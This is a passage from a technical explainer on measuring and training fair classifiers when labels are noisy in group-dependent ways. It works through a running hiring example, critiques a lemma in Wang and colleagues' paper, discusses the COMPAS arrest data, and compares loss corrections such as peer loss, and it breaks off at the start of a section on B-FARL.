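- a(g) = P(Y = 0 | Ỹ = 1, G = g), the share of recorded positives in the group who are truly negative;
- b(g) = P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 0, G = g), the share of recorded negatives in the group who are truly positive.

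In group B of the running example, 200 labels are wrong. The flip rate e1 is 200/500, or 40%, but the contamination rate b is 200/700, or 29%. Every positive label in the group is correct, so a is zero.

Error rates among cases with the same true label can differ greatly from error rates among cases with the same assigned label. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an AI model that labels job postings as remote or not. In one set of 3,562 postings, the model missed 44 of the 60 remote jobs (73%) and wrongly flagged 10 of the 3,502 others (0.3%). But it flagged only 26 postings in total, so 38% of the flagged postings were wrong, while only 1.2% of the unflagged ones were remote. In a second set of the same size, with 1,403 actual positives, the miss rate was lower (53%), but misses made up 26% of the unflagged cases because positives were much more common.

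The base rate therefore links the two. If π is the base rate of a group, the share of positive labels in its data is

π̃ = π(1 − e1) + (1 − π)e0,

and the contamination rates are

a = (1 − π)e0 / π̃ and b = πe1 / (1 − π̃).

### From true rates to observed rates and back

If the classifier decides from the features and the group, then under group-dependent noise it accepts a group's qualified members at the same rate whether their labels are right or wrong. The same holds for the group's unqualified members.

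The people with positive labels are a mixture. A share 1 − a of them are true positives, whom the classifier accepts at the rate TPR, and a share a are true negatives, whom it accepts at the rate FPR. The people with negative labels are also a mixture, so

- observed TPR = (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR;
- observed FPR = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR.

Solving these two equations for the true rates gives

- TPR = [(1 − b) × observed TPR − a × observed FPR] / (1 − a − b);
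- FPR = [(1 − a) × observed FPR − b × observed TPR] / (1 − a − b).

The mixture model comes from *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), by Scott, Blanchard and Handy. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), by Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, gives the same formulas in terms of false negatives. Lamy and colleagues use the same algebra for people listed under the wrong group.

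Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed TPR − observed FPR = (1 − a − b) × (TPR − FPR).

Label noise thus makes a classifier look worse at telling the two classes apart than it is. However, it changes the balanced error, which is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, by the same formula for every classifier. Menon and colleagues point out that the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the observed labels therefore also has the lowest on the true ones, and it can be found without knowing a or b. Fairness checks don't have this advantage, because they compare groups with different contamination rates.

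The formula gives the rule "accept the strong" an observed FPR of 2/7 × 75% + 5/7 × 25% = 39% in group B, which matches the count in the previous section. The true FPR is 25% in both groups, so a fair classifier appears to violate equalized odds by 14 percentage points.

A classifier can also look fair on the observed labels but be unfair on the true ones. Training under equalized odds selects the classifier that decides some of group A's cases by lottery. On the observed labels, both groups then have a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 39%. On the true labels, the FPR is 39% in A and 25% in B, so unqualified applicants from A are more likely to be accepted. The classifier's accuracy in A also falls from 75% to 68%, even though that group's labels were correct.

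### When only positives lose their labels

If nobody unqualified has a positive label, a is zero and the first formula becomes observed TPR = TPR. Blum and Stangl's recovery result relies on this equality. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, prove the result in the context of criminal justice, along with the correction for the FPR:

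FPR = (observed FPR − b × TPR) / (1 − b).

For group B, this gives (0.393 − 0.286 × 0.75)/0.714 = 0.25, the correct value. If instead only negatives flip, b is zero, so the observed FPR is correct. The observed TPR is below the true TPR for any classifier better than chance.

The observed TPR is correct only if the remaining positives are a random sample of all the true positives. Suppose past assessors in group B overlooked a third of the qualified strong applicants and 60% of the qualified weak ones. The data would still contain 300 positives, but 250 of them would be strong, so the observed TPR of "accept the strong" would be 83% instead of 75%.

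The problem is worse if the decisions being checked also determine which labels are wrong. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses data in which accepted people have correct labels but rejected people may not. The observed TPR then equals the true TPR times the number of people whose true label is positive, divided by the number recorded as positive. Suppose an employer had accepted only the strong applicants in group B and recorded everyone else as unqualified. The data would contain 375 positives instead of 500, and the observed TPR would be 75% × 500/375 = 100%.

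### Constraints that do harm

Wang and colleagues argue that fairness constraints on noisy labels can make a classifier both less accurate and less fair. One of their two opening examples has two yes-or-no features, which give four types of people. Group A has 100 people of each type and correct labels. Group B has 600 people, and a quarter of its labels are wrong in each direction. The classifier does not use group membership as an input.

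| Type | Group A: truth | Group A: people | Group B: truth | Group B: people | Group B: positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | negative | 100 | negative | 300 | 75 |
| (0, 1) | negative | 100 | positive | 100 | 75 |
| (1, 0) | positive | 100 | positive | 100 | 75 |
| (1, 1) | positive | 100 | positive | 100 | 75 |

Without a constraint, the classifier with the fewest errors on the data accepts the last two types. Judged by the true labels, it makes no mistakes in A and 100 in B, where it rejects the type (0, 1). Its observed TPR is 100% in A and 50% in B, so it fails a test of equal opportunity. Under the constraint, the best remaining choice is to accept (0, 1) and (1, 1). The observed TPR is then 50% in both groups, but the TPR on the true labels is 50% in A and 67% in B. Judged by the true labels, this classifier makes 200 mistakes in A, up from none, and still makes 100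 in B.

Their Theorem 1 covers an extreme case of this harm. Two groups are identical, except that one group's labels are correct and the other's are flipped at the same rate in both directions. If a classifier has the same TPR in both groups on the labels in the data, its TPR must equal its FPR. The classifier is then useless, because it accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often.

The formulas above show why. A single rule has the same true rates in two identical groups. Its measured TPR is TPR in the clean group and (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR in the noisy one. These are equal only if a × (TPR − FPR) is zero, so whenever some recorded positives are false, TPR must equal FPR. A classifier that can treat the groups differently can instead make the measured TPRs equal by being slightly stricter with the clean group.

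In Blum and Stangl's model, too, only one group has flipped labels, although Wang and colleagues describe its noise as uniform across groups when they contrast the two results. The more important difference is the direction of the flips. When only positives flip, a is zero, and Theorem 1's conclusion no longer follows.

### The Adult case study

Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on the Adult income dataset. They flipped 30% of the women's labels in each direction, left the men's labels unchanged, and trained one classifier without a constraint and one with an equal-TPR constraint.

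| | Women, no constraint | Women, equal TPR | Men, no constraint | Men, equal TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 97.12% | 96.44% | 92.40% | 98.26% |
| FPR | 53.35% | 78.11% | 46.81% | 84.32% |
| Accuracy | 91.62% | 88.32% | 80.39% | 72.97% |

The constraint reduced the difference in TPR from 4.7 percentage points to 1.8, but accuracy on the men, whose labels were correct, fell by more than 7 points. Judging by the figures, about 69% of the men and 89% of the women belong to the positive class, which suggests that "positive" here means earning $50,000 or less. Calling every man positive would be right about 69% of the time, and the constrained classifier is less than 4 points more accurate on them.

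It is less clear that Theorem 1 explains the loss. Because 89% of women are in the positive class, flipping 30% of labels leaves only about 5% of the women's positive labels false (a ≈ 0.05). The theorem assumes exactly equal rates, but training usually allows a small gap δ, and the theorem's reasoning then only requires TPR − FPR to be at most δ/a. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, which the paper uses for Adult in its main experiments, that limit would be 40 points. The constrained classifier's TPR − FPR is well below it, at 14 points for men and 18 for women. The two groups in Adult also have different base rates, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, as the paper acknowledges.

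A second experiment on the same dataset found a smaller loss. It again flipped only the women's labels, but it used equalized odds as the constraint and averaged the results over five runs. "Violation" is the largest difference between the groups in TPR or FPR, measured on correct test labels.

| Flip rate among women | Overall accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.76% | 0.47% |
| 10% | 83.22% | 3.91% |
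| 20% | 82.08% | 3.83% |
| 30% | 81.36% | 7.23% |
| 40% | 79.58% | 5.14% |

At a 30% flip rate, accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with correct labels. Overall accuracy in the case study was about 78%, given that men make up roughly two thirds of the dataset. Fairness declined more consistently, since even a 10% flip rate raised the violation about eightfold.

### A lemma with the wrong rates

The paper's other theorems rest on a formula for the true rates, Lemma 1:

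- TPR = (1 − e1) × observed TPR + e1 × observed FPR;
- FPR = e0 × observed TPR + (1 − e0) × observed FPR.

Wang and colleagues present the lemma as an extension of Menon and colleagues' result to noise that depends on the group. The two look alike, but the earlier result converts true rates to observed ones using contamination rates, while the lemma converts observed rates to true ones using flip rates.

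The proof starts correctly, by dividing the true positives into those with a positive label and those with a negative one:

TPR = (1 − e1) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Ỹ = 1, Y = 1) + e1 × P(Ŷ = 1 | Ỹ = 0, Y = 1).

Wang and colleagues then drop the condition Y = 1 from both probabilities, which turns them into the observed TPR and FPR. This requires the prediction to be independent of the true label given the observed label. They argue that this holds because the classifier learned only from noisy labels, so all its information about the true label comes from the noisy one.

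But a classifier also uses a person's features, and these carry information about the true label. Of the 700 people in group B with a negative label, 200 are qualified and 500 are not. The rule "accept the strong" accepts 150 of the 200, or 75%, but only 125 of the 500, or 25%. The proof replaces the 75% with the average for all 700, which is 39%. The lemma therefore gives

TPR = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.39 = 0.61.

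| Rates for "accept the strong" in group B | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| On the true labels | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| On the observed labels | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| According to Lemma 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| According to the formulas with contamination rates | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The lemma's correction makes the observed TPR wrong when it was already right, and leaves the observed FPR at its wrong value. In general, the lemma multiplies the difference between the two observed rates by 1 − e1 − e0, which makes the classifier look even worse. Flipped labels bring the observed rates closer together, so a correction has to move them further apart.

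The paper's opening example also contradicts the lemma. In group B, the constrained classifier has an observed TPR of 1/2 and an observed FPR of 1/6. With flip rates of 25%, the lemma gives a true TPR of 0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/6 = 0.42, but the true TPR calculated from the counts is 0.67.

The lemma would hold for a classifier that memorised the recorded labels and repeated them, because its predictions would depend on the true label only through the recorded one. But the paper assumes group-dependent noise. Under that assumption, if a rule uses only features and group, its predictions give no further information about the recorded label once the true label is known. In a group with any flipped labels, both conditions can hold only if the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

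There appears to be no published correction. The error affects the training method as well as the theorems, because Wang and colleagues build the lemma into the method's fairness constraints.

### What remains of the theorems

Theorem 1 still holds, although its published proof contains the same faulty step. The argument with contamination rates proves it, provided some examples recorded as positive are actually negative.

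Theorem 2 states that if the flip rates are the same in every group, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the noisy labels has the same true TPR in every group. Theorem 3 covers unequal flip rates. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds on the noisy labels, the theorem puts the true gaps between two groups at

- TPR gap = |observed TPR − observed FPR| × |difference in e1|;
- FPR gap = |observed TPR − observed FPR| × |difference in e0|.

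Both results need repair. Let t be the observed TPR and f the observed FPR, and suppose they are the same in every group. The correct formulas then give, for each group,

- TPR = t + a(t − f)/(1 − a − b);
- FPR = f − b(t − f)/(1 − a − b).

The main message of Theorem 3 still holds. A classifier can satisfy equalized odds on the observed labels and violate it on the true ones, and the violation grows with t − f, so a classifier that fits the noisy labels better can be more unfair. But the size of the gap depends on contamination rates, and the theorem can predict a gap in the wrong rate (TPR or FPR). In the running example, training under equalized odds selects a classifier for which Theorem 3 predicts a TPR gap of 0.36 × 0.4 ≈ 14 percentage points and no FPR gap. The TPRs are actually equal and the FPRs differ by 14 points, which matches the predicted size only because the base rate is 50%.

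Equal flip rates are not enough for Theorem 2, because they produce different contamination rates if the base rates differ. Suppose that in both groups 40% of truly positive examples are labeled negative and no truly negative examples are labeled positive, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in the other. The contamination rate b is then 29% in the first group and 9% in the second. If the observed TPR is 75% and the observed FPR is 35% in both groups, the true FPR is 19% in the first and 31% in the second, so equalized odds holds on the observed labels but not on the true ones.

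Unequal flip rates can be harmless. If 40% of positives flip to negative in a group with a base rate of one half, and 20% flip in a group with a base rate of two thirds, then b, the share of observed negatives that are truly positive, is 29% in both groups. Equalized odds on the observed labels then implies equalized odds on the true ones. So an auditor who knows only that one group's labels are less reliable cannot tell whether there is a true gap, or how large it is.

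### Arrests as a record of crime

Fogliato and colleagues ask how many wrong labels it would take to overturn a finding about fairness. They study tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. A positive label means reoffending, so it is the unfavourable one. Developers and critics of these tools usually measure reoffending by new arrests, but the police do not catch everyone who reoffends. In surveys, White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing are not a major factor in the racial gap in arrests.

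The analysis concerns "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being arrested. For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues assume that there are no false arrests and that the records of Black defendants are correct. The hidden recidivists among White defendants then represent the extra crimes that go unrecorded in that group. Fogliato and colleagues fix the hidden share, meaning hidden recidivists as a proportion of all White defendants, and calculate the range of results over every possible choice of who these people are, without assuming that they are a random sample of White reoffenders.

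The main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Critics of the report replied that different rates of reoffending could explain this, and that a given COMPAS score corresponded to the same rate of rearrest in both groups.

For White defendants, the observed FPR was 23% and the false negative rate 48%. Whether hidden recidivists make the true disparities larger or smaller depends on how many of them the tool rated as high risk:

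- The gap in false positive rates is smaller than it appears only if the tool rated fewer than 23% of them as high risk.
- The gap in false negative rates is smaller than it appears only if the tool rated more than 52% of them as high risk.

Hidden recidivism among White defendants cannot shrink both the false positive gap and the false negative gap. The first shrinks only if the tool rates fewer than 23% of hidden recidivists as high risk, and the second only if it rates more than 52% of them as high risk. Between 23% and 52%, both gaps are larger than they appear. If the labels followed the group-dependent model, the tool would rate 52% of hidden recidivists as high risk, the same share as for recidivists whom the police arrested. The measured false negative rate would then be correct, and the true false positive rate would be below 23%. For example, if one in five White defendants without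 a new arrest had reoffended, the true false positive rate would be (0.23 − 0.2 × 0.52)/0.8, or 16%.

If the hidden share is 12%, White and Black defendants have the same rate of reoffending, so the critics can no longer attribute the disparities to a difference in base rates. Fogliato and colleagues found that for most possible choices of hidden recidivists, the disparities were greater than in the arrest data, and that no choice made both error rates equal across the groups.

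The finding that COMPAS scores mean the same for both groups is more fragile. A hidden share of 4% could be enough to overturn it in a standard regression test, depending on who the hidden recidivists were, and 7% might be enough whoever they were. In a second test, which compares rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels, 20 hidden recidivists were enough if all had a score of 8. Limiting how many could have the same score raised that number only to 30. Zhang and colleagues prove that enforcing group sufficiency on biased labels leaves scores miscalibrated for the true labels.

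The same method can also remove an apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006. Measured by arrests, the tool overestimated the risk of White offenders. But if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders had reoffended without being arrested, the apparent bias would no longer be statistically significant. The police had arrested 13,552 others, so the flip rate, the share of White recidivists who were not arrested, would be 6.9%.

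These thresholds describe the most favourable or unfavourable arrangement of the errors, and Fogliato and colleagues consider such extremes unlikely. Without assumptions about who escapes arrest, the ranges quickly become too wide to be informative. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for both groups, meaning a random reoffender has a 69% chance of scoring higher than a random non-reoffender. The true AUC for White defendants could be from 0.63 to 0.76 with a hidden share of 5%, and from 0.51 to 0.84 with a hidden share of 12%.

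In another experiment on the COMPAS data, Fogliato and colleagues compared two classifiers that aimed for equal opportunity on the arrest labels with two that had no fairness constraint. For the unconstrained pair, no hidden share up to 20% could make the true error rates equal. For the constrained pair, the rates could be equal once the hidden share exceeded 8%. They conclude that the constrained methods did better under label noise, which is more encouraging than the Adult case study. However, the label errors here run in only one direction, and under the group-dependent model such errors don't change the TPR.

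## How is a classifier trained when the flip rates are known?

Suppose an employer knows that past assessors marked 40% of the qualified applicants in group B as unqualified. The employer can't tell which 200 of the group's 700 negative labels are wrong, but knowing the rate is enough to change how errors are counted in training. Researchers proposed several ways to do this between 2013 and 2021. In practice someone has to estimate the flip rates first, but the methods are easiest to follow if the rates are known.

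### A loss that averages out the flips

A loss function ℓ(t, y) gives the penalty for predicting t when the label is y, which is either 0 or 1. The simplest loss counts errors, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced ℓ with a corrected loss, ℓ̃, whose average over the possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. The corrected loss must therefore satisfy one equation for true positives and one for true negatives:

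(1 − e1) ℓ̃(t, 1) + e1 ℓ̃(t, 0) = ℓ(t, 1)

e0 ℓ̃(t, 1) + (1 − e0) ℓ̃(t, 0) = ℓ(t, 0)

They have exactly one solution:

ℓ̃(t, 1) = [(1 − e0) ℓ(t, 1) − e1 ℓ(t, 0)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

ℓ̃(t, 0) = [(1 − e1) ℓ(t, 0) − e0 ℓ(t, 1)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

This version uses the same two rates for everyone. Wang and colleagues adapted it to group-dependent noise by using the rates for each person's group.

In group A of the running example, both rates are zero and the loss stays as it was. In group B, where e1 = 0.4 and e0 = 0, the loss is

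- 5/3 × ℓ(t, 1) − 2/3 × ℓ(t, 0) for a recorded positive;
- ℓ(t, 0) for a recorded negative.

A qualified applicant in B has a positive label with probability 0.6, so the average loss is 0.6 × [5/3 × ℓ(t, 1) − 2/3 × ℓ(t, 0)] + 0.4 × ℓ(t, 0), which equals ℓ(t, 1). An unqualified applicant always has a negative label, so the loss is ℓ(t, 0). Both are the losses for the correct labels.

In effect, each recorded positive counts as 5/3 positives and cancels 2/3 of a negative. The strong applicants in B have 225 positive and 275 negative recorded labels. The correction turns these into 375 and 125, which are the true counts.

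| Rule for group B | Errors on the observed labels | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the strong | 350 | 250 |
| Reject everyone | 300 | 500 |
| Accept everyone | 700 | 500 |
| Accept the weak | 650 | 750 |

The last column equals the number of errors on the true labels. It matches exactly because the example contains exactly the expected number of flips; in real data it would match only on average. Blum and Stangl's reweighting also led to the right decisions here, but it estimated the share of positives among strong applicants at 66%, whereas the corrected loss gives the true share of 75%.

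Flips in one direction are also common outside fairness research. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing positive labels as a special case of class-conditional noise. It also points to the closely related problem of learning from positive and unlabeled examples, which requires the base rate instead of a flip rate. In group B, the base rate is 50% and 30% of the labels are positive, so e1 = 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

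### Negative losses and added variance

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can be negative even if the original never is. Accepting a recorded positive in group B has a loss of −2/3. These negative values offset the penalties for accepting qualified people whose labels are wrong.

But they offset them only on average, and the result depends on which labels happened to flip. In group B, accepting the strong makes 250 fewer true errors than rejecting everyone. If assessors flip each label independently, the corrected estimate of this difference has a standard deviation of

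2 × √[375 × e1/(1 − e1)].

At a flip rate of 40%, that is about 32 errors, so the algorithm will almost certainly choose the right rule. At 90%, it is 116 errors, nearly half the difference the algorithm is supposed to detect.

Natarajan and colleagues proved a general bound on the excess loss for bounded losses. Its main term is proportional to (1 + |e1 − e0|)/(1 − e1 − e0), which is 7/3 for group B's rates. For linear classifiers, the term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting this factor takes about 5.4 times as much data. With e1 = 0.9 and e0 = 0, the factor is 19, and offsetting it takes 361 times as much.

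Training also needs a loss that an algorithm can minimise efficiently, which usually means a convex one. The corrected loss stays convex if the original is convex and has the same second derivative for both labels. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition, but the hinge loss of support vector machines doesn't. For the logistic loss, with a score t that the model turns into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the corrected loss for a recorded positive in B simplifies to

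ℓ(t, 1) − (2/3)t.

The correction thus adds only a linear term, but this term has no lower limit. A model flexible enough to tell every applicant apart could reduce its training loss indefinitely by giving recorded positives ever higher scores, memorising the labels instead of correcting them.

If both flip rates equal η, the corrected error count is (errors − η)/(1 − 2η) per person. This only shifts and rescales the original count, so the rules keep the same order within a group, in line with Angluin and Laird's result. The correction does matter when the same rule applies to two groups. If η = 0.3 in one group and the other group's labels are correct, the correction multiplies differences in error count between rules by 2.5 in the noisy group, which restores the influence that group lost through the noise.

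### Moving the threshold

A simpler remedy leaves the loss alone and changes the cut-off for accepting someone. If p is a person's true probability of being positive, the probability of a positive label is

(1 − e1 − e0)p + e0.

The best classifier accepts people whose p exceeds 1/2. At p = 1/2, the formula gives (1 − e1 + e0)/2, so an algorithm that has learned to predict the observed labels should use this value as its threshold instead of 1/2. For group B, the threshold is 0.3, which accepts the strong applicants, 45% of whom have positive labels, and rejects the weak ones, 15% of whom do. Group A's threshold stays at 0.5.

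A threshold for each group requires knowing a person's group when making the decision. Building the same change into training avoids this. With α = (1 − e1 + e0)/2, Natarajan and colleagues give each mistake on a recorded positive a weight of 1 − α and each mistake on a recorded negative a weight of α. They prove that the expected weighted total equals the true error multiplied by (1 − e1 − e0)/2, plus a constant that is the same for every classifier. In group B, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Accepting the strong gives a weighted total of 75 × 0.7 + 275 × 0.3 = 135, and rejecting everyone gives 300 × 0.7 = 210. The difference of 75 is 0.3 times the true difference of 250 errors.

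Because that multiplier depends on the flip rates, training one classifier for several groups also requires dividing each group's costs by its own multiplier. This gives a weight of 7/3 to recorded positives in B and a weight of 1 to everyone else. Blum and Stangl found the same factor of 7/3 by matching the share of positives in group A. The two methods agree here only because the base rate is one half. With a base rate of 20% in both groups, Blum and Stangl's factor would be 1.83, while the factor based on the threshold would still be 7/3.

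None of these weights is negative, and they also work with the hinge loss. In a journal version, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) stress that the argument covers existing methods, such as weighted logistic regression and support vector machines with unequal error weights. The drawback is that the method gives the right decisions but not the right probabilities.

The original experiments compared the corrected logistic loss with a cost-weighted support vector machine on six standard datasets. When 30% of positives and 10% of negatives had flipped, the corrected loss was more accurate on four datasets and the weighted machine on two. Some differences were large, such as 84.4% against 57.0% on Heart. When 40% of each class had flipped, the methods often learned little. Both reached 65.9% accuracy on Diabetes, where labeling everyone negative would give about 65%. The rates or weights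 were chosen by cross-validation on the noisy data, so the experiments did not test the methods with known flip rates.

### Backward and forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the corrected loss to any number of classes. They wrote it in terms of the transition matrix, T. For group B, with the positive class first, the matrix and its inverse are

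| | T: Ỹ = 1 | T: Ỹ = 0 | Inverse: first column | Inverse: second column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5/3 | −2/3 |
| Second row | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows of the inverse matrix contain the coefficients of the corrected loss. Multiplying the losses by this matrix is called backward correction because it reverses the flips. With two classes, it is the same as Natarajan and colleagues' method. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) calls loss correction with a transition matrix arguably one of the most popular ways to deal with label noise.

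Forward correction changes the predictions instead. The model predicts the true label, and the matrix converts this into a prediction of the observed label. An ordinary loss compares the converted prediction with the observed labels. If the model gives an applicant in B a probability p of being qualified, the predicted probability of a positive label is 0.6p. The best fit for strong applicants satisfies 0.6p = 0.45, so p = 0.75. The best fit for weak applicants satisfies 0.6p = 0.15, so p = 0.25.

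The losses are never negative. With the usual logarithmic loss, a recorded positive has a loss of −ln(0.6p), which is never below 0.51. A recorded negative has a loss of −ln(1 − 0.6p), which reaches only 0.92 when the model gives the applicant a probability of p = 1 of being qualified. Without the correction, the loss in that case would be infinite. The model can therefore treat a negative label as a probable mistake without a large penalty.

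Backward correction has a stronger guarantee than forward correction. Its average loss on the noisy labels equals the average loss on the true labels for every classifier and any loss function, so it also ranks imperfect classifiers correctly. Forward correction guarantees only that the best possible classifier is the same as with true labels, and the proof requires a suitable loss and a model flexible enough to represent that classifier. In theory, backward correction is therefore safer for simple models.

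For neural networks, Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction usually worked better. They attribute this to the training process rather than to statistics, because inverting the matrix can produce coefficients of very different sizes, which makes the loss harder to minimise. The table shows test accuracy when the method was given the matrix.

| Data and artificial flips | No correction | Backward | Forward |
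|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews: 40% in one class, 5% in the other | 58.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| MNIST digits: 60% in some classes | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 images: 20% in some classes | 89.0% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 images: 60% in some classes | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% |

The film reviews are the closest to the running example because they have two classes and mostly one-sided flips. Backward correction did slightly better on them, though the order reversed with a second type of network. On CIFAR-10 with 20% flips, backward correction did worse than no correction, although each CIFAR-10 result comes from a single run.

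Patrini and colleagues also used a million clothing photographs from the web with real labelling errors. They calculated the matrix from 50,000 images that had both a noisy and a curated label. Accuracy was 68.9% without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. The gain was much smaller than with artificial flips, even though the matrix was based on curated labels.

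### Peer loss

In *Peer Loss Functions*, Liu and Guo (2019) proposed a loss that doesn't require the flip rates. The idea comes from peer prediction, a technique for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check the truth. It scores a person's report by how well it agrees with another person's report on the same question, minus how well it agrees with reports on unrelated questions. The subtraction removes any reward for always giving the most common answer.

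Peer loss applies the same subtraction to a classifier. For each example i, the algorithm draws two other examples, j and k, at random and computes

ℓ(prediction for i, observed label of i) − α × ℓ(prediction for j, observed label of k).

The second term measures how well the classifier would do if the labels were unrelated to the people. In the simplest version, α = 1.

In group B, 30% of labels are positive. A rule that rejects everyone disagrees with 30% of the actual labels and 30% of labels drawn at random, so its peer loss is zero. A rule that accepts the strong disagrees with 35% of the actual labels but 50% of random ones, so its peer loss is negative.

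| Rule for group B | Observed error | Error on random labels | Peer loss | Peer loss / 0.6 | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the strong | 35% | 50% | −0.15 | −0.25 | 25% |
| Reject everyone | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Accept everyone | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Accept the weak | 65% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 75% |

The right rule has the lowest peer loss. With α = 1, flips multiply every classifier's expected peer loss by 1 − e1 − e0, here 0.6, so they never change how the classifiers rank. If a classifier can use a separate rule for each group, the algorithm can find the best classifier without knowing any flip rate.

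A rule shared between groups is harder to learn, because the multiplier gives groups with noisier labels less influence. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each person's peer loss by 1 − e1(g) − e0(g) and draw the random examples from that person's group. They show in Theorem 4 that if half of each group is truly positive, the expected group-weighted peer loss equals the true error minus one half. The last two columns of the table show this relationship.

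The condition on the classes is important. If the base rate is not one half, minimising peer loss with α = 1 finds the classifier with the largest difference between TPR and FPR, which need not be the one with the fewest errors. Wang and colleagues give a formula for α that deals with unequal classes, and it simplifies to

α = (e1 − e0)/(1 − 2π̃),

where π̃ is the share of positive labels. They describe the method as needing only the sum of the flip rates, but this formula also needs their difference, and someone who knows both the sum and the difference knows both rates. In practice they choose α by trial and error on a validation set. Since the right value can differ between groups, a single α for everyone is a compromise.

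### Adding corrected fairness constraints

Wang and colleagues combine each loss with constraints meant to equalise the true TPR and FPR. With the corrected loss, they estimate the true rates with the formulas of their faulty Lemma 1. With peer loss, they start from the group's acceptance rate and add or subtract

(1 − e1 − e0)/2 × (observed TPR − observed FPR).

This expression also follows from the lemma, so the lemma's error affects both sets of constraints but not the losses. In the running example, both sets make the rule "accept the strong" look unequal between the groups. They would therefore rule out the best classifier, which the corrected loss alone would find.

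Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on versions of five datasets, flipping the training labels at rates that varied by group and leaving the test labels unchanged. In Adult, they flipped 55% of positive labels and 35% of negative labels for men, and 15% and 45%, respectively, for women. This is heavy noise, since the men's rates add up to 0.9 and labels contain no information when the rates add up to 1.

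Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, followed by the largest gap between groups in TPR or FPR. The last two columns show results with the true flip rates, and figures for noisy training data are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Correct labels | Noisy labels, no correction | Corrected loss | Group-weighted peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.8% / 0.5% | 76.1% / 8.4% | 81.2% / 1.5% | 77.0% / 1.2% |
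| COMPAS arrests, two groups | 65.2% / 2.3% | 60.7% / 3.0% | 61.7% / 0.5% | 63.8% / 1.8% |
| COMPAS arrests, four groups | 66.0% / 5.9% | 53.7% / 12.9% | 65.7% / 0.9% | 60.3% / 1.4% |
| COMPAS violent crime, four groups | 60.2% / 0.4% | 52.2% / 7.2% | 53.1% / 4.8% | 55.6% / 2.1% |
| German credit | 74.5% / 0.7% | 70.5% / 2.7% | 68.5% / 11.8% | 70.0% / 0.0% |
| Law students | 90.7% / 0.6% | 90.2% / 2.7% | 90.3% / 0.4% | 90.3% / 0.0% |

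Peer loss reduced the gap in every row, and the corrected loss did so in every row except German credit, a dataset of only 1,000 people. But a useless classifier that gives everyone the more common label also has no gap. In German credit, 70% of people have that label, so such a classifier would get 70.0% accuracy and no gap, the same result as peer loss. In Adult, it would be about 76% accurate, only a percentage point below peer loss.

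The best evidence for the corrected loss comes from the COMPAS arrest data with four groups, where it recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the flips and reduced the gap from 12.9 to 0.9 percentage points. On Adult, its accuracy was also well above that of a constant answer, but varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 3.4 points).

Wang and colleagues also tried both corrections in the milder experiment described earlier, which flipped only the women's labels in Adult.

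| Flip rate among women | Gap, no correction | Gap, corrected loss | Gap, peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

Peer loss reduced the gap at every level, but the corrected loss reduced it only at the two higher ones. The three methods differed in accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Every corrected version changed both the loss and the constraint, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. Testing the same losses with constraints based on contamination rates would be useful.

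Correcting labels that are already right can do harm. On the unaltered Adult data, with estimated flip rates, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% with the corrected loss and to 81.2% with peer loss, and the gap rose from 0.5% to more than 3.5% with both. On the unaltered arrest data, the corrections reduced the gap and lowered accuracy by less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the arrest labels may contain more human bias than the Adult labels. The result is only weak evidence of that, because they measured the gap using those same labels.

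### B-FARL

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification*, developed peer loss into a method without explicit fairness constraints. They call it B-FARL, short for Bias-Tolerant Fair Regularized Loss. Instead of drawing random examples, it uses the average over all the labels in a person's group. The loss for one person is

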